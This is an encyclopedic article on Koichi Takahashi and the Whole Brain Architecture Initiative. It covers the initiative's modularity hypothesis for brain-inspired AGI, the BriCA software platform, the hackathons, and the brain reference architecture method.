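# Koichi Takahashi and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

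## The founding of the initiative and the hypothesis it set out to test, 2013 to 2015

Koichi Takahashi is a Japanese computational biologist who served as vice-chair of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a Tokyo nonprofit that promotes research towards human-like artificial intelligence modelled on the brain. He runs a laboratory at RIKEN, Japan's national institute for scientific research, and is a professor at Keio University. RIKEN BDR's page *Laboratory for Biologically Inspired Computing* lists his research themes as robots that carry out biological experiments, computing architectures inspired by the brain, and E-Cell, a program for simulating a living cell at whole-genome scale.

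Cell simulation is the older part of Takahashi's work. In 2004 he and colleagues published a method for running several algorithms, each on its own timescale, inside a single model of a cell. His entry in the grants database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics lists a grant from 2013 to 2016 for simulating how signals travel through cells, and another from 2017 to 2021 for a parallel computing architecture inspired by the brain. Both fields involve the engineering problem of making many different programs run together as one system.

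WBAI wanted an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can learn and solve problems across many domains. The AI programs of the time were specialized, so one that played chess could not also drive a car. Hiroshi Yamakawa, the AI researcher who chairs WBAI, told the Future of Life Institute that AGI would resemble human intelligence in handling problems its designers had not anticipated.

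WBAI pursues AGI through the whole brain architecture approach. Developers write a machine-learning module (a program that acquires its function from data) for each part of the brain, then connect the modules as the brain connects its parts. Engineers can combine learning programs in an enormous number of ways, and most of the combinations are presumably useless. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, argues that the brain is an existing example of general intelligence, so it makes sense to limit the search to designs that resemble it.

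Engineers had little precedent for borrowing an organism's whole organisation. Yamakawa's lecture slides from January 2017, *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ* ("The whole brain architecture approach"), include a chart of engineering that imitates living things. Engineers had often succeeded in borrowing single parts, such as quiet train pantographs modelled on owls, water-repellent surfaces on lotus leaves, and image-recognition networks on the visual system. Yamakawa wrote "no examples?" in the quadrant for borrowing an organism's whole organisation. He argued that the brain could still guide the integration of a large system, even where it taught engineers no new principle of computation.

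### From a study group to a nonprofit

Yamakawa had joined Fujitsu's research laboratories in 1992 to work on linking and stacking neural networks, learning programs loosely modelled on nerve cells. He recalls in the slides that he could not join them into one learning system at the time. According to Dentsu-ho, a trade publication of the advertising company Dentsu, he began promoting AGI in Japan after attending a conference on it in Oxford in 2012.

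In the summer of 2013, Yamakawa began discussing with Yuji Ichisugi and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo whether a brain-like AI had become feasible. Ichisugi, of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, models the cerebral cortex. Yamakawa described the discussions in a Dentsu-ho interview, *人工知能が人類を超える時、 何が起きるのか* (2015) ("What happens when AI surpasses humanity?"). Progress in neuroscience and in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had prompted the discussions. By the end of the year the three were running a seminar series in Tokyo. Yamakawa counts sixteen meetings between December 2013 and October 2016, with about 200 people at each. Younger members formed their own group in August 2014.

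The media company Dwango opened an AI laboratory in November 2014 with Yamakawa as its director, and Ichisugi and Matsuo became visiting researchers there. On 21 August 2015 the organisers of the seminars incorporated as a nonprofit, WBAI, and began looking for companies to support it. A survey of Japanese AGI work published on the blog rondelionai in November 2015 described WBAI's main objective as fostering a research community around the approach. The abstract of *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2016) also gives its purpose as supporting research. WBAI therefore meant to get other people, many of them volunteers, to build the parts, rather than operate as an ordinary laboratory.

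Takahashi was not one of the three people who started the movement in 2013, but he was working on the project before the nonprofit existed. A conference paper from the spring of 2015, with Takahashi as first author, lists him at Dwango's laboratory as well as at RIKEN and Keio. WBAI's slides from 2015 already show him as vice-chair. A chart in Yamakawa's 2017 slides shows Matsuo and Takahashi as vice-chairs under Yamakawa, but doesn't give their appointment dates or duties. Takahashi visibly took charge of software. At a BICA 2015 conference session titled *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*, held in Lyon in November 2015, Yamakawa introduced the approach and Takahashi spoke on open development platforms for it.

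It is less clear whether Takahashi is still vice-chair of WBAI. In *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) lists WBAI among his four affiliations but gives no office there. He also chairs the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a separate nonprofit. Hayashi (2025), a fellow ALIGN director, introduced him by his posts at ALIGN, Keio and RIKEN, and identified Yamakawa as head of WBAI. According to NII, Takahashi remains a team director at RIKEN as of 2026.

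### The central hypothesis

*Design and Development of a Generic Software Platform for Cognitive Computing*, the spring 2015 paper by Takahashi, Itaya and colleagues, states WBAI's central hypothesis in full. They present it as the project's common premise, and Yamakawa, the paper's last author, uses the same Japanese wording in his slides, so it would be wrong to credit the hypothesis to Takahashi alone.

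The hypothesis is that the brain works by combining learning machines in a particular way, each with a well-defined function. It also includes the claim that people can build a general-purpose intelligent machine that equals or exceeds human ability by imitating this arrangement with artificial learning machines. The claim about the brain and the claim about engineering could each be true without the other. Engineers might reach human ability with modules even if the brain is not modular, or the brain might be modular in a way that nobody manages to copy.

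Takahashi and colleagues then name three open questions inside the hypothesis, and they warn that the list may be incomplete.

They begin with a reason to doubt that the brain is modular. The human cortex has about 2 × 10⁸ minicolumns, which are narrow vertical groups of neurons, and each is linked to roughly 6 × 10⁴ others. If the links were random, a signal from one minicolumn would reach only 0.03% of the cortex in one step. In two steps it could take (6 × 10⁴)² = 3.6 × 10⁹ paths, an average of 18 per minicolumn. The probability of missing any given minicolumn would then be about e⁻¹⁸, so only about three of the 200 million would be out of reach. A cortex wired this way would be close to a single undivided network, with no natural boundaries between modules. Since the cortex has enough links for this, any modules must come from the pattern of those links.

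Anatomy suggests that the links are not random. Takahashi and colleagues point to separate units at several scales: organs such as the neocortex, cerebellum, hippocampus and basal ganglia; areas within the neocortex, such as the primary and secondary visual areas; and parts of an organ, such as CA1 and CA3 in the hippocampus. An engineer would naturally guess that each unit has its own function.

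It is still a guess that anatomical borders mark the borders between modules. The paper's modularity hypothesis concerns computational independence, meaning that one should be able to describe what a part does by its inputs, outputs and internal state, without looking inside its neighbours. Two organs with quite different cells may carry out one function together, and a single area may take part in several functions. Yamakawa later allowed for this by counting the loop between the neocortex and the basal ganglia as a circuit in its own right, although it crosses an organ boundary.

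The approach requires that each organ of the brain can be written as a learning algorithm. This means finding a single consistent principle, much shorter than a list of every neuron and connection, from which a program can reproduce what the organ does. Even a modular brain might have modules that can only be described by such a list. Takahashi and colleagues add that the algorithms must be known by the time the architecture is complete, so the project depended on discoveries that other researchers had yet to make.

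Some candidates existed in 2015. The paper mentions Ichisugi's BESOM, a model of the neocortex, and MOSAIC, a model of how the cerebellum controls movement. A well-known account explained the basal ganglia in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward which actions to prefer. The neocortex also gave reason for hope because its structure is much the same throughout, although different areas handle vision, language or movement. Yamakawa took this uniformity as a sign that one mechanism acquires many functions, in which case a single standard algorithm might cover the whole neocortex, the largest part of the brain. But the candidates did not cover the whole brain. As late as 2021, Yamakawa acknowledged that neuroscientists had described the operating principles of only a few regions.

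A person's abilities seem different in kind from those of any one learning program, and it is not obvious that combining programs would ever close the gap. To close it, the combined modules must do what none can do alone, a property Takahashi and colleagues call non-additivity. Their smallest example has three neurons. Neuron C fires only when A and B fire at the same moment, so the pair produces an activity that neither A nor B could cause alone. Their engineering example is a system that writes captions for photographs, in which one network recognises what is in the picture and a second turns the result into a sentence.

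These examples show that non-additivity occurs, but they fall far short of showing that it leads to general intelligence, as the authors acknowledged. The captioning systems joined only two learning machines. The authors did not consider the Deep Q-Network, a then-famous DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games, to be modular, because its designers had built the reinforcement-learning part into the output of a single neural network. To make the approach convincing, they wrote, researchers would need many working cases in which two or preferably three or more learning machines, connected in imitation of the brain, achieved something hard for any one of them. They planned a public hackathon to look for such cases.

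Takahashi and colleagues proposed to settle all three questions by trying to build the machine. They argued that too much of the relevant neuroscience and machine learning was missing to test the hypothesis on paper, and they described their software platform, BriCA, as a tool for verifying it through construction. A working machine would confirm the claim about engineering and lend some support to the claim about the brain, but a failure would show rather little, since the builders could always suspect a missing algorithm or a wrong connection.

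### Modules instead of neurons

The session in Lyon ended with a panel titled "Is WBA whole brain simulation?". The two are easy to confuse because both aim to reproduce a whole brain in software. A whole-brain simulation imitates the physical behavior of neurons, their connections and the signals between them, on the expectation that intelligence will appear once the physics is right. WBAI's developers wanted to reproduce what each part of the brain computes, using any program that could do it.

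Yamakawa considers it highly possible that a simulation would reproduce human-like intelligence if scientists fully understood the physical processes behind thought and could put them into equations. But he objects that neuroscience has not reached that point. Nobody can record the activity of a whole brain in enough detail in space and time, and even a perfect recording would not show which of the many processes in living tissue matter for brain function.

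WBAI's view of how much detail a modular design needs changed over time. In 2017 Yamakawa described the basic policy as starting with the coarsest possible model and refining it only where necessary. By 2021 he had concluded that a model with one block for the neocortex and one for the hippocampus is too crude to reproduce cognition, while one that includes the chemistry inside neurons requires too much design work and computing power. WBAI settled on an intermediate level, modeling groups of similar neurons within a region. This follows the anatomy more closely than the original picture of a handful of connected organs, but is much less detailed than simulating each cell.

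### What the founders expected in 2015

The founders believed the time was right for their approach because of deep learning. Since the 1950s, AI researchers had been good at programming what Yamakawa calls "adult" intelligence, such as logic and planning, which people understand well enough to write down. They had failed to program "child" intelligence, such as recognising a cup, which people do without knowing how. Deep learning could acquire these abilities from data. It also provided a working substitute for the neocortex, the part of the brain that had been the obstacle to the founders' approach.

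Takahashi and colleagues concluded that deep learning had in essence solved three basic problems of AI: how a program can tell which facts bear on a situation (the frame problem), how its symbols come to refer to things in the world (symbol grounding), and how it can gain knowledge without experts typing it in (the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck). They believed this removed the largest obstacle to human-level AGI. The only evidence they cited was a 2012 paper in which a very large network learned, without labels, to detect high-level features in images. That result is good evidence for the claim about knowledge acquisition but much weaker evidence for the other two.

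Less than two years later, Yamakawa was more guarded. He told students that deep learning reached human-like performance within a specific task and with enough data, but that it lacked generality, the ability to act sensibly where data are scarce by recombining knowledge from elsewhere. He also listed a group of abilities, including creativity and morality, as having no solution in sight.

In 2015 the initiative's founders held that AGI could be built by 2030, on a roadmap that went from a rodent's architecture to an ape's and then to a human's. Rodents came first because neuroscientists know far more about their brains. Yamakawa's slides quote Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, naming the same milestone, a rat-level AI, as his company's goal for 2016. A timeline in the same slides puts the step towards a finished human-like AGI at "202X".

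Takahashi and colleagues described the project's aim as completing AGI early and in Japan, whereas Yamakawa in 2017 wanted the first AGI to be a public good for the whole world, developed by an open community. The 2015 paper gives no target year. It calls for stable research on a scale of ten years, which is compatible with 2030 but does not commit Takahashi to that date.

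## The software platform and the hackathons, from 2015

WBAI's developers needed a way to run many learning programs together to test the central hypothesis by building a machine. One laboratory might write a vision network and another a model of memory. Anyone joining the two would have to decide how often each runs, what format they use to exchange data, and what to do when one is slower. If all groups made these decisions separately, they could not easily reuse each other's modules.

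Takahashi and colleagues designed BriCA (Brain-inspired Computing Architecture) to handle timing and communication for all contributors. They expected a large community in which some people would design cognitive architectures (the overall plans of systems that perceive, decide and act) and others would write learning algorithms or train the assembled system.

### Why the team wrote its own platform

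Software for joining separate programs already existed. Robot middleware such as ROS connects the programs that read a robot's sensors and drive its motors, but Takahashi and colleagues judged it weak at handling complex models, in which modules contain smaller modules, and at managing the order in which modules learn. Data-analysis tools such as Weka and Jubatus, and modular simulators such as Simulink and Takahashi's own E-Cell, were poor at responding to outside events as they happen, which a robot's software must do.

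The team gave no test results to support these general judgements, and accepted that one of the existing packages might eventually become suitable. Their better reason for starting afresh was that they did not yet know exactly what the platform should do, and writing a prototype was a way to find out. They wrote version 0 in Java and revised their requirements based on that work.

The final list has eight requirements. The platform should accept any learning program as a plug-in, connect any number of them in a hierarchy, and let any two communicate in a standard format. It should work with robots and game engines, run in real time when the environment requires it, and stay fast as the number of modules grows. It should also support training schedules and development by people working in different places. Version 0 did not meet all of these requirements.

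### How version 0 runs a set of modules

A module in version 0 has input ports, output ports, an internal state and an update interval. Each port holds a list of numbers. The developer of a module supplies one function, named "fire", which takes the inputs and the current state and returns new outputs and a new state:

out, states ← fire(in, states)

A BriCA module's behaviour depends only on its inputs and its own past. Under the modularity hypothesis, parts of the brain have this kind of independence. Because BriCA is modular by design, a developer can use it to test whether a modular machine works, but not whether the brain is modular.

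A scheduler calls each module when its update interval has passed, and the module's outputs stay constant between calls. Takahashi and colleagues based the scheduler on his 2004 method for cell simulation. It can run in real time or in virtual time, where it jumps from one scheduled event to the next.

Each update has three phases:

1. In the input phase, the module copies the current values from the output ports connected to it.
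2. In the fire phase, it runs its function and keeps the results in a temporary store.
3. In the output phase, it moves the results to its output ports, where other modules can read them.

A made-up example shows why the temporary store matters. Module A counts up by one at each update and outputs the count. Module B keeps a running total of the numbers it receives from A and outputs that total. Both start at zero and update at the same interval, and the scheduler finishes each phase for both modules before starting the next.

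| Time | Value B has read from A | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 0 |
| After the first update | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the second update | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first update, B reads A's old output, 0, before A replaces it with 1, and in the second update B reads the 1. The result is the same whichever module runs first, so the computer can run both at once on separate processors. If A changed its output port in the middle of its computation, B might read 0 on one run and 1 on another, depending on which module finished first.

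The team also chose to move data between modules by message passing, in which a module sends its data to the modules connected to it. In the alternative, a shared-memory design, all the modules read and write a common store and have to take turns when they need the same part of it. Message passing suits a large system better because the modules can run on separate machines with separate memories.

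### How fast the messages must travel

Takahashi and colleagues estimated how quickly BriCA would have to deliver messages in a model of the whole brain. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, so the team assumed that nothing in the brain happens faster than once per millisecond. If communication may take no more than 1% of each millisecond, each message must arrive within 10 microseconds, however many modules the system contains.

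In version 0 of BriCA, a one-way message took about 100 nanoseconds, a hundredth of the allowance. Systems such as ROS typically needed tens to hundreds of microseconds to pass a message between separate processes. But the team measured BriCA's delay with an empty message inside a single process, and a model of the whole brain would need more than one.

They put the brain's computing power at about one petaflop, or 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, a commonly quoted figure. A processor core of the time could perform at least 10¹⁰ operations per second (10 gigaflops), so the model would need 100,000 cores, or a million if the brain's true figure were ten times higher. The team thought a supercomputer could conceivably guarantee delivery of real data within 10 microseconds between any two of 100,000 threads, but that this was rather demanding for hardware most people could obtain.

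The target may be stricter than necessary, because BriCA's modules represent whole brain regions rather than single neurons. In the final report on his 2017–2021 grant, *Proposal and Demonstration of Asynchronous Parallel Information Processing Architecture*, Takahashi (2022) associates interactions between areas of the cortex with rhythms of a few cycles per second. At five cycles per second, each cycle lasts 200 milliseconds, so the same 1% rule would allow 2 milliseconds per message. Ordinary networks can deliver messages that quickly, which would be enough if finer timing between regions does not matter.

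### The maze demonstration and the remaining problems

To try out version 0, the team ported CITTA to it, a cognitive architecture that Yamakawa and others had published in 1998. A CITTA agent observes its situation, forms an intention that should bring it closer to a given goal, and puts the intention on top of a stack. It then acts on the top item and observes the result. The team turned this decision process into a BriCA module and connected it to a maze in the style of the game *Rogue*.

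The demonstration showed that BriCA could run a complete cycle of perception and action. It did not test the central hypothesis, because the decision process was a single module and the team reported no comparison of abilities. It also made little use of the scheduler, because the maze advanced only after the agent had decided.

Moving CITTA exposed a problem with the data format. BriCA's modules exchange lists of numbers, and the team defended this format by arguing that brain regions communicate through the firing rates of neurons. But planning and language often need tree structures, such as a goal divided into subgoals, and CITTA used them internally. A program can in principle encode each position in a tree as numbers, but the team did not attempt this in version 0.

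Version 0 also lacked hierarchy. All its modules were on one level, whereas the neocortex, for example, divides into areas. The team expected contributors to often replace one crude module with several finer ones, but the lack of nesting made this hard to do without changing the rest of the system.

The hardest problem was interference between modules that learn. Suppose a vision module gradually changes the numbers it uses to represent a wall. A planning module trained on the old numbers will start to make mistakes, although nothing inside it has changed. If both keep learning, each has to keep adapting to changes in the other. Adding modules can therefore make a system worse, although the project hoped to gain abilities by combining them.

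Takahashi and colleagues proposed to manage this through a curriculum, a plan for what each module learns and when. They noted that the lower areas of the visual system seem to settle first as the brain develops. A developer could likewise train a vision module, stop it from changing, and then train the planner. But the vision module can then no longer adapt if the planner needs different information. The team wanted BriCA to let people try and share curricula, but had not yet found one that worked in general. In 2021, Yamakawa was still warning that systems become rapidly harder to control as developers add learning components.

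### Later versions and their users

Google released TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, in November 2015. Takahashi read the source code and praised the design highly in a WBAI post, the opening of which survives on the bookmarking service Hatena Bookmark. He considered TensorFlow closer to data-analysis software and BriCA closer to ROS. TensorFlow and BriCA both describe a program as a network of parts. TensorFlow's parts are mathematical operations that together form one data-processing pipeline, while BriCA's are whole modules of a robot or a cognitive architecture.

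Takahashi later made a stronger case for a separate platform. In a talk abstract, also on Hatena Bookmark, he argued that a machine on the scale of the brain would need a huge number of processors working in parallel, because single processors had almost stopped getting faster. Most neural networks update all their parts in step, and TensorFlow and similar packages reflected this. The standard training method, backpropagation, sends an error signal backwards through the entire network, so its parts must wait for one another. The brain has no central clock to keep its parts in step. Takahashi saw removing this bottleneck as one of the important problems for brain-inspired AI.

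However, backpropagation can remedy interference. It adjusts all the parts of a network together to reduce a single error, so a planner and a vision network trained this way adapt to each other. Developers who give it up for speed need another way to keep the modules compatible.

The team presented version 1 of BriCA in 2016. They had earlier said that their work on this version would focus on showing more generally that combined modules can do what no single module can. With the grant that followed, worth 85.15 million yen in total, Takahashi focused more on scale. He set out to extend BriCA to modules that contain other modules and run in parallel without a common clock. He describes the resulting software as a framework for hierarchical components that can use several graphics processors or a parallel computer. His group also developed a language for describing how modules connect, a task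 that had required Java code in version 0.

They used BriCA to run a learning system based on the circuit between the neocortex and the basal ganglia, and confirmed that it worked. Takahashi's report does not compare the system's performance with that of its separate parts or of an ordinary neural network, so it does not show that the brain-like design had any advantage.

The most impressive results in the report concern a learning method rather than BriCA. Takahashi's group trained each layer of a network on its own local objective, so that no layer had to wait for an error signal from the layers above. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the method came close to the accuracy of conventional training. It also ran very efficiently in parallel, both on a machine with several graphics processors and on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. This supports Takahashi's view that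 training need not be synchronous, at least for a fairly easy image-recognition task, but the experiments did not involve coordinating modules with different functions.

There is little evidence that BriCA spread far beyond WBAI and its collaborators. By 2021 even Yamakawa listed it as one option for running a brain-like system, alongside TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras. Those packages had far more users and ready-made components, and Takahashi and colleagues had predicted in 2015 that BriCA's usefulness would depend heavily on its library of modules. Takahashi's laboratory has nevertheless maintained the platform, and RIKEN BDR still lists BriCA's development among the laboratory's projects.

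### The hackathons as a test of the hypothesis

Takahashi and colleagues hoped that the hackathons would supply the working examples their hypothesis lacked. To be convincing, an example would need to show at least that the combined system outperformed both each of its modules working alone and a single undivided network with the same training data and computing power. Without the second comparison, the improvement might come from having a larger system rather than from arranging it like a brain.

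Seven teams took part in the first hackathon in September 2015, and a model of place cells won. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The model is mainly evidence about whether developers can write one organ of the brain as a learning algorithm, and weaker evidence about what happens when they combine several.

WBAI held the second hackathon from 8 to 10 October 2016 at Keio University's Hiyoshi campus, in cooperation with the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. According to the announcement on Hatena Bookmark, the theme was autonomy, which the organisers defined as an unbroken cycle of perceiving, deciding and acting. They asked participants to make "something" with a simple brain-like architecture that was already connected to a virtual world in a game engine, so teams did not have to connect a learner to an environment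 themselves. But such an open task gave the teams no common measure of success, so it was better suited to attracting developers than to testing the hypothesis.

A later study of a hackathon entry comes closer to what the founders wanted. In *Analysing Behavior Leaning of Hippocampus Model that Connects Episodic Memory and Value* (2018), Tsutsumi, Kayanuma and colleagues examined a model they had proposed at a WBAI hackathon. It linked memories of particular episodes to the value of what had happened in them. An agent with this link learned how to act from a few experiences. Deep learning is powerful but slow, and Tsutsumi and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other.

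This is a good example of joining two functions to gain a specific advantage that people have over most learning programs. It is still a single model of one ability. The group was also close to the initiative, since its senior member, Takashi Omori, had advised the BriCA team in 2015.

In 2019 WBAI supported the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition organised by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge. The organisers adapted tests of animal cognition for software agents in a virtual arena and received more than 60 entries. GoodAI's *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020) lists ten categories, including avoidance, spatial reasoning, numerosity and object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, written by the organisers, emphasises efficient action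 in situations unlike those an agent has met before. This emphasis makes the competition a better test of generality than a single game or maze.

WBAI contributed a $4,000 prize for the most biologically plausible entry, meaning the one that best matched the findings of neuroscience. Naoya Arakawa, who worked at WBAI and had helped develop BriCA, put the competition's total prize money at $32,000 in *Socially Beneficial Agents with Biologically Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The rules in Animal-AI Olympics' *AAI2019-WBA* (2019) required entrants for the prize to explain in 1,000 to 1,500 words how their program resembled the brain, including its structure.

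The prize therefore rewarded resemblance to the brain, separately from the ability tested in the main competition. The central hypothesis predicts that the two are connected. With 60 entries, the organisers could have looked for this connection by ranking the programs on both measures. Choosing the most plausible entry could not reveal it, because a program may closely resemble the brain and still fail most of the tests.

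WBAI next turned to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In 2020 it ran a "Modelathon", for which participants submitted descriptions of models. One entrant, onejgordon (2020), published a description titled *Generative Embodied Memory (GEM)* on the code-sharing site GitHub. Readers can check such descriptions against neuroscience, but they need a running program to test what a model can do.

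Entrants to the fifth hackathon, which closed on 1 November 2021, had to submit their code and an agent they had already trained, according to the rules on CodaLab's *The 5th Whole Brain Architecture Hackathon*. The organisers could then run every entry on the same tasks and, in principle, remove a module to see which abilities disappeared. Removing modules would have tested the founders' claim about combined modules more directly than a prize for biological plausibility.

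## A reference architecture of the brain for developers, 2017 to 2026

With BriCA, contributors could run modules together, but they still had to work out which modules to write and how to connect them as the brain does. In a 2021 press release from the University of Tokyo, Yamakawa recalled that WBAI had begun without a clear method for turning neuroscience into software. Three problems became apparent over several years. Few people knew both neuroscience and software development, and it was hard to train more. No one person could master all the findings about the whole brain. Developers also had to choose how much anatomical detail to copy.

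Nor could they leave the search for a working design to a computer, which Yamakawa thought too expensive for the time being.

WBAI's answer was to have people who know neuroscience write a specification for programmers to build from. This specification, the brain reference architecture (BRA), is a standard description of the brain's wiring and its supposed functions.

### From a cortical algorithm to a specification

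Under the grant that Takahashi led from 2017 to 2021, the group had first tried to define something narrower, a "master algorithm framework" that listed the requirements for any program standing in for a piece of neocortex. According to Takahashi's final report, the program needed five inputs and three outputs to link it to other cortical areas and to structures such as the thalamus and hippocampus. It had to sort continuous data into discrete categories, use signals from higher areas to select information from the senses, and predict the next item in a sequence. It also had to respond faster when developers split it across more processors.

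The group used this list to test a type of neural network that learns sequences. The network's external behavior met the requirements except for two memory functions, but its internal structure was too complicated to be a plausible model of the neocortex. A list of inputs, outputs and abilities is therefore a weak guide to building something brain-like, because very different mechanisms can satisfy it.

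The group settled the format of the BRA in the 2019 fiscal year, according to Takahashi's *2020 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*. The group then began to fill in data for the basal ganglia and other regions.

The method is mainly Yamakawa's work. NII lists two 2017 conference papers on the cortex that he wrote with Naoya Arakawa and Takahashi, and the three also wrote a 2020 paper on using a BRA to judge how brain-like an AI system is. Yamakawa alone wrote the 2021 paper that sets out the whole method. In it he thanks Takahashi, among others, for helping to develop the method, and acknowledges the grant that Takahashi led. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji, Takahashi and four others later published a plan for finishing the project, *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development* (2023).

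### The two halves of a BRA

The anatomical half is the brain information flow (BIF), a network diagram with arrows. Each node is a circuit, which can be as large as the entire visual cortex. Each arrow is a bundle of nerve fibres that carries signals from one circuit to another. Contributors also record details such as the animal species, the neurotransmitter, the number of cells or fibres, and the papers that support the entry.

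The smallest node is a "uniform circuit", a group of neurons of the same type in the same region. An arrow can end at a circuit of any size but must start from a uniform circuit. Yamakawa explains that a receiving neuron can chemically identify the type of neuron contacting it. All the fibres from one uniform circuit can therefore count as one signal, which a programmer can treat as one variable.

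The functional half is the hypothetical component diagram (HCD). Software engineers draw component diagrams to show the parts of a program and what those parts exchange. In an HCD, each component corresponds to a circuit in the BIF, and each link carries a signal with a stated meaning. Yamakawa calls the diagram hypothetical because nobody can guarantee that the brain works that way.

His main example is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. In the reinforcement-learning account, they work as an actor-critic system. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Both learn from the temporal-difference (TD) error, the difference between what the critic expected and what it now has reason to expect:

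δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the critic's estimate for the old situation, and V(s′) is its estimate for the new one. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

Suppose a rat walks down a corridor to a junction that smells of food. It has not eaten yet, so r = 0. If the critic gave the corridor a value of 0.5 and gives the junction 0.8, and γ is 0.9, then:

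δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22

The move turned out better than expected, so the critic raises its estimate for the corridor and the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. If the junction had been worth only 0.4, the error would have been −0.14 and both changes would have gone the other way.

In the BIF, an arrow labelled "dopamine" leaves the substantia nigra pars compacta, a small region of the midbrain. The matching arrow in the HCD is labelled "TD error" and leaves the component that calculates that error. Part of the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, corresponds to the component that calculates the value of each action. A programmer can write both components without knowing any anatomy.

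Neuroscientists had worked out this account before WBAI wrote it down as a BRA. The example shows that the notation can express a known theory clearly, but not that WBAI's method can discover the function of a region that nobody understands.

### Finding functions from anatomy

For less well understood regions, Yamakawa proposed the Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID) method. It has three steps:

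1. The designers choose a region and its overall function, record the surrounding anatomy as a BIF, and check that at least one component diagram could turn the region's inputs into its outputs. They do these tasks in parallel, since the anatomy may change their view of where the region ends or what it does.
2. They divide the overall function into smaller ones in as many ways as they can think of, matching the parts to the region's circuits and connections. Each division is a candidate HCD.
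3. They reject candidates that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development, and assign the functions in the surviving diagram to the circuits in the BIF.

For instance, designers could reject a diagram of the basal ganglia that calculated the TD error in a circuit with no path to the striatum, because the error could not reach the component that has to learn from it.

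Neuroscientists more often identify a circuit's function by finding activity that correlates with something outside the brain, as the activity of place cells does with an animal's location. Yamakawa points out that this works best near the senses and muscles, or where the activity has an obvious link to behaviour. In most of the brain, neurons mix many kinds of information. Anatomical data cover nearly the whole brain, at least in rodents, so designers can apply SCID much more widely.

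But the wider coverage comes with weaker evidence, because a wiring diagram only limits what neurons could be doing, whereas a correlation measures what they do. SCID also works by elimination, so it cannot find the right answer if the designers don't think of it in the second step.

The first researchers to use SCID looked for the part of the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that tracks an animal's position from its own movements. Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021) then covered more of this region in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*. They built a statistical model of how hidden causes, such as the animal's location, produce what it senses. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021) is a plan for extending this approach to the entire brain.

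The links in such a model cannot form loops, although brain circuits often do. Akira Taniguchi, a robotics researcher at Ritsumeikan University, explains two workarounds in the slides *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots* (2025). Designers assign some links to predicting sensations from causes and others to inferring causes from sensations. They can also delay a signal so that it takes effect at the next time step. These changes let the program run, but its structure no longer matches the anatomy exactly.

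### Building programs and merging them

Takahashi's team had found with BriCA that modules which learn at the same time can disrupt one another. To address this, Yamakawa proposes stub-driven development. Developers first build the whole system from stubs, simple stand-ins for unfinished parts that follow fixed rules, then replace them one by one with components that learn. If the system starts malfunctioning, they know which replacement to examine. The learning components can still disrupt one another in the finished system.

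Developers who follow this procedure get a program for the task that its HCD describes. A general intelligence must also use what it learns in one task to solve another, so Yamakawa proposed merge development, in which developers combine components from separate programs when the components correspond to the same brain circuit.

Suppose one team writes a program that moves a camera like an eye and another writes one that finds food in a maze. Without a common plan, developers would struggle to tell which parts do similar work. If both teams followed a BRA, each program might have a component for the same part of the striatum. Developers could then keep the component that resembles the brain more closely, or write a new one that combines the strengths of both.

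Keeping only one of the two components is risky because they may do different things even though they correspond to the same circuit. Yamakawa acknowledges that a component's function depends on the HCD its developers used. If developers discard the maze program's striatum, they may lose an ability that the eye-movement version never had. A successful merger would be good evidence for the central hypothesis, since it would show that one brain-like part can serve several abilities.

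In 2021 merge development was still a plan. In February 2025 Taniguchi and colleagues presented a merger of BRA data on the hippocampus and the amygdala. Nakashima, Taniguchi and colleagues had described the hippocampus for its role in spatial cognition, and the amygdala is involved in fear. Taniguchi expects a program built from the merged data to let a robot take emotion into account as it navigates. So far the team has merged two specifications, which is easier than merging working programs that have each learned from experience.

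### Two checks of biological plausibility

A program written from a BRA can differ from the brain because the BRA is wrong or because the programmers did not follow it. Yamakawa therefore proposed checking separately whether the BRA agrees with neuroscience (adequacy) and whether the software agrees with the BRA (fidelity).

To pass the adequacy check, a new BIF entry must add something to the database and have direct or indirect support from neuroscience, normally in at least one peer-reviewed article. Reviewers check whether an HCD could perform the region's function and compare its structure and behaviour with the anatomy and neural activity in the BIF. Requiring only one supporting article is a lenient standard in a field where findings often conflict, but a stricter rule would leave much of the brain out of the database.

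Yamakawa lists four ways to judge fidelity. Developers can compare the program's structure with the BIF, the behaviour of its components with the HCD, and the activity of its components with recordings from the brain. They can also measure how well the whole program performs, though this is an odd test of resemblance, since a program can do a task well without working anything like a brain.

He also suggests damaging part of the program and comparing the result with the effects of a brain injury. This is a more demanding test than matching healthy behaviour, which a designer can achieve by tuning the program. Making it fail in the same ways as a patient would be much harder unless its parts divided the work as the brain does.

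### The four milestones and how far WBAI has come

The 2021 paper has a roadmap without dates. Yamakawa named four milestones on the way to a brain-inspired AGI:

1. a BIF for almost the whole brain;
2. HCDs that cover almost the whole brain;
3. integrated software that covers almost the whole brain;
4. a search for AGI among the designs that neuroscience allows, mainly by running the integrated software in virtual environments.

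He warned that something might still be missing once all the parts seemed to work together, but expected the gap to become clear at that stage.

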